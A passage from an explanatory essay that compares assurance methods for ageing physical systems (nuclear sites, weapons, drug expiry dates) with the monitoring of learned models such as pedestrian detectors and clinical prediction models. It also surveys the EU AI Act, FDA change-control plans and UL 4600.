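This exposes the problem but doesn't solve it. The ten years of seal data fit θ = 1.16 with almost no discrepancy about as well as they fit θ = 1 with a discrepancy of 0.02t², but the two explanations predict losses of 35 and 48 units at year 30. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in 2014, using a simple example, that ignoring discrepancy leads to biased and overconfident answers. Including it corrected the predictions within the range of the data, but to recover the true θ they also needed realistic prior knowledge of what the discrepancy looked like.

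Statisticians often represent the discrepancy δ with a Gaussian process. Far from the data, its prediction returns to the prior, as with the curve y = x² earlier, and the prior usually assumes a discrepancy of zero. At year 30, the Gaussian process would widen the interval without moving it towards 48, and the prior would determine the width.

Simulators used to test driverless cars have the same weakness. Engineers might tune one until a detector misses as many pedestrians in simulated sunshine as in real sunshine. That match is only weak evidence that the simulated snow is realistic in the ways that affect the detector.

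### Does a learned model have a margin?

To calculate M, engineers must first choose what to measure. Raboin recommends a measurable quantity directly connected to both the part's performance and the cause of failure. For a metal bracket, stress is usually better than load because the metal's strength is also expressed as a stress.

A learned model has no obvious equivalent. For a single image, the closest candidate is the margin between the model's score and its decision threshold. The two imaginary pedestrian detectors that add up evidence from an outline and a shadow both have a margin of 0.5 by day. At night, the one that relies mostly on outlines still has a margin of 0.3, while the other scores 0.2 below the threshold. Measuring the daytime margin more precisely would not reveal this difference. Someone who knew that the second detector relied on shadows could track how faint they were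 getting, but nobody specifies or records which features a real network uses.

Averages over many cases are more promising. The AUROC of Kopanitsa's system A, the intensive-care model, fell from 0.82 in validation to 0.78 in later use. If a hospital required at least 0.75, the margin would have shrunk from 0.07 to 0.03. With a U of 0.02, the ratio of margin to U would have dropped from 3.5 to 1.5, which is a useful early warning.

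The same system would later have failed a hospital's requirement that the calibration slope be at least 0.85. Its margin would have been 0.03 in the first six months and negative after that. Like a warhead, a learned model needs a separate ratio for each way it can fail, so someone has to identify all of those ways.

These ratios are useful only while the decline is gradual. Rust and radiation damage often follow known laws, and even when a part breaks suddenly, the crack that broke it may have been growing for years. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software can work on one input and fail on a barely different one. A model's average can also change suddenly. Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses after a software release, which no trend in the earlier record could have predicted. An average margin also covers only the conditions in the data. A detector that has never been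 used in snow could have a steady margin every month until the first snowfall, much as a part's ageing can go undetected until an accident.

### Which methods carry over?

Cameras and other sensors are physical parts, so the nuclear methods apply to them almost unchanged. A manufacturer could age some cameras in an oven and take others from old cars, then photograph the same streets with these and with new cameras, and run the detector on all the pictures. This would show how many more pedestrians the detector misses as cameras wear, but not how the streets themselves will change.

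A reactor operator tests an aged sample of steel against a known requirement. A stored copy of the learned model itself does not age, so an assessor doesn't need to keep special specimens of it. The assessor instead needs a fresh sample of cases with correct answers, because the cases the model must handle can change.

Testing does not damage software, though it can damage stored hardware. Young and Moulton (2014), in *Applicability of Industrial Test and Evaluation Practices to Nuclear Weapons*, describe military electronics that spent years in storage. Up to half of the routine confidence tests broke the equipment or wrongly rejected good units, and reliability improved when the military tested less. A hospital, by contrast, can test its model on as many cases as it can label.

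Sandia's method for handling manufacturing changes also applies to software updates. When a new material or process shifts the measurements, Diegert and colleagues require engineers to split the parts into separate populations, each with its own margin, uncertainty and trend. An overall crash record pools the miles driven on every software version, which can hide a bad release.

The rule about worst conditions also applies to learned models. An assessor following it would judge YOLO11m by its night score of 0.32, even for a car that rarely drives after dark.

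According to Young and Moulton, one rocket-motor manufacturer predicts ageing from a model of the underlying chemistry and physics, then tests a few motors. Results that match the prediction increase confidence in it, while a mismatch means something unknown is going on. This approach may be harder to copy for learned models, because nobody has a comparable theory of how a detector's accuracy will change. An assessor can still write down a forecast before each round of labelled cases and investigate when the forecast is wrong.

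Expiry dates are probably the easiest method to adopt. US drug makers guarantee a medicine's strength and safety until a fixed date, typically one to five years after manufacture, although the medicine may well last longer. The Defense Department reportedly saved a lot of money by having the Food and Drug Administration test its ageing stocks and extend the dates of those that were still good. A claim about a learned model, such as "misses at most 0.2% of stop signs", could also have an expiry date, which testers could extend if the model still met the claim on a new sample of stop signs.

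Ten years would be far too long for most learned models. In the earlier random-walk example, keeping accuracy within 3 points of the last result required a new test about every two months. A fixed schedule alone is also not enough. ONR wants operators to consider extra inspections after accidents and extreme weather. The equivalent for a model would be a new test after a software update, a new hospital form or a change in traffic laws.

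### Europe's AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The purpose is to check that the system continuously complies with the Act, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 72*. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that the system no longer complies must fix, withdraw, disable or recall it.

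The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check before a system goes on the market, only after a "substantial modification". *Recital 128* gives as examples a new operating system, a new software architecture and a new intended purpose. Systems that keep learning in use are exempt if the provider specified the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. A new speed limit is not a modification of the system, so the provider has to detect its effects through its own monitoring.

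Under Article 44 of the Act, a certificate from an outside assessor lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and extending it requires a reassessment. But many high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, need only the provider's own assessment, which does not expire.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Most of these requirements do not apply to cars because cars have their own safety rules.

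The postponement does not mention Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the monitoring duty as applying to some product-related systems since 2 August 2026. Even if that reading is right, the requirements that monitoring is meant to check don't apply to those systems until 2028, so the duty requires little in practice for now.

The Omnibus also dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers therefore have considerable freedom to decide what to measure, how often to measure it, and how large a decline counts as serious.

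### Plans for changing medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get future changes authorised in advance. Its final guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens explains that such a plan describes the changes the maker intends to make and how it will assess them. Another law firm, Ballard Spahr (2025), stresses that the maker has to carry out the changes exactly as planned.

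For a sepsis model like Kopanitsa's system B, a plan might allow the maker to retrain once a year on the latest two years of records, and to release the new version only if its AUROC is at least 0.80 and its calibration slope is between 0.9 and 1.1. The maker would need a new submission to predict a different disease.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) makes it easier to update an ageing model but doesn't require anyone to do so. Most makers of AI devices don't have one, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, which covers research on devices from 2023 to 2025.

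The FDA has dealt with monitoring separately. In a draft guidance from January 2025, it warned that performance "may change or degrade over time" and advised makers in general to have a monitoring plan (quoted in HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). Later that year, when it had authorised 1,250 AI devices, the agency asked for public comment on how to measure performance in use. It noted that the usual tests on old records or fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions (Medical Device Network, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, 2025). FDA guidance is not legally binding, so makers have a good deal of choice about what to monitor.

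### UL 4600 and the unchanged model

UL 4600 is a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, including driverless cars. A maker that follows it must write a safety case and keep it valid for as long as the product is in use. To do this, the maker attaches safety performance indicators to the claims in the safety case. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold means the claim is false. The maker then has to correct the product or the argument.

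For example, a claim that cars recognise closed freeway lanes could have an indicator that counts how often cars enter them. This count would show a problem even if nobody got hurt, which a crash record would not. But UL 4600 sets no acceptable crash rate, and the maker chooses the indicators and thresholds.

| System of rules | What prompts a new assessment | What the operator or maker decides |
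|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear sites | The calendar, usually every ten years, as well as changes to the plant | How to show that each part is still safe |
| EU AI Act | A substantial modification, or the expiry of an outside certificate | What to monitor, and how much decline matters |
| FDA change plans | A significant change that the plan does not cover | Whether to have a plan, and whether to update at all |
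| UL 4600 | A change to the product, or evidence against a claim | Which indicators and thresholds to use |

These rules differ most for a system that never changes. A nuclear operator has to justify even an unchanged plant again every decade. Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk AI system already on the EU market when the new requirements start to apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, and its maker can keep selling new units of the same model. Only systems meant for public authorities must comply by a fixed date, 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore keep using a model from 2027 for many years without meeting the Act's accuracy requirements.
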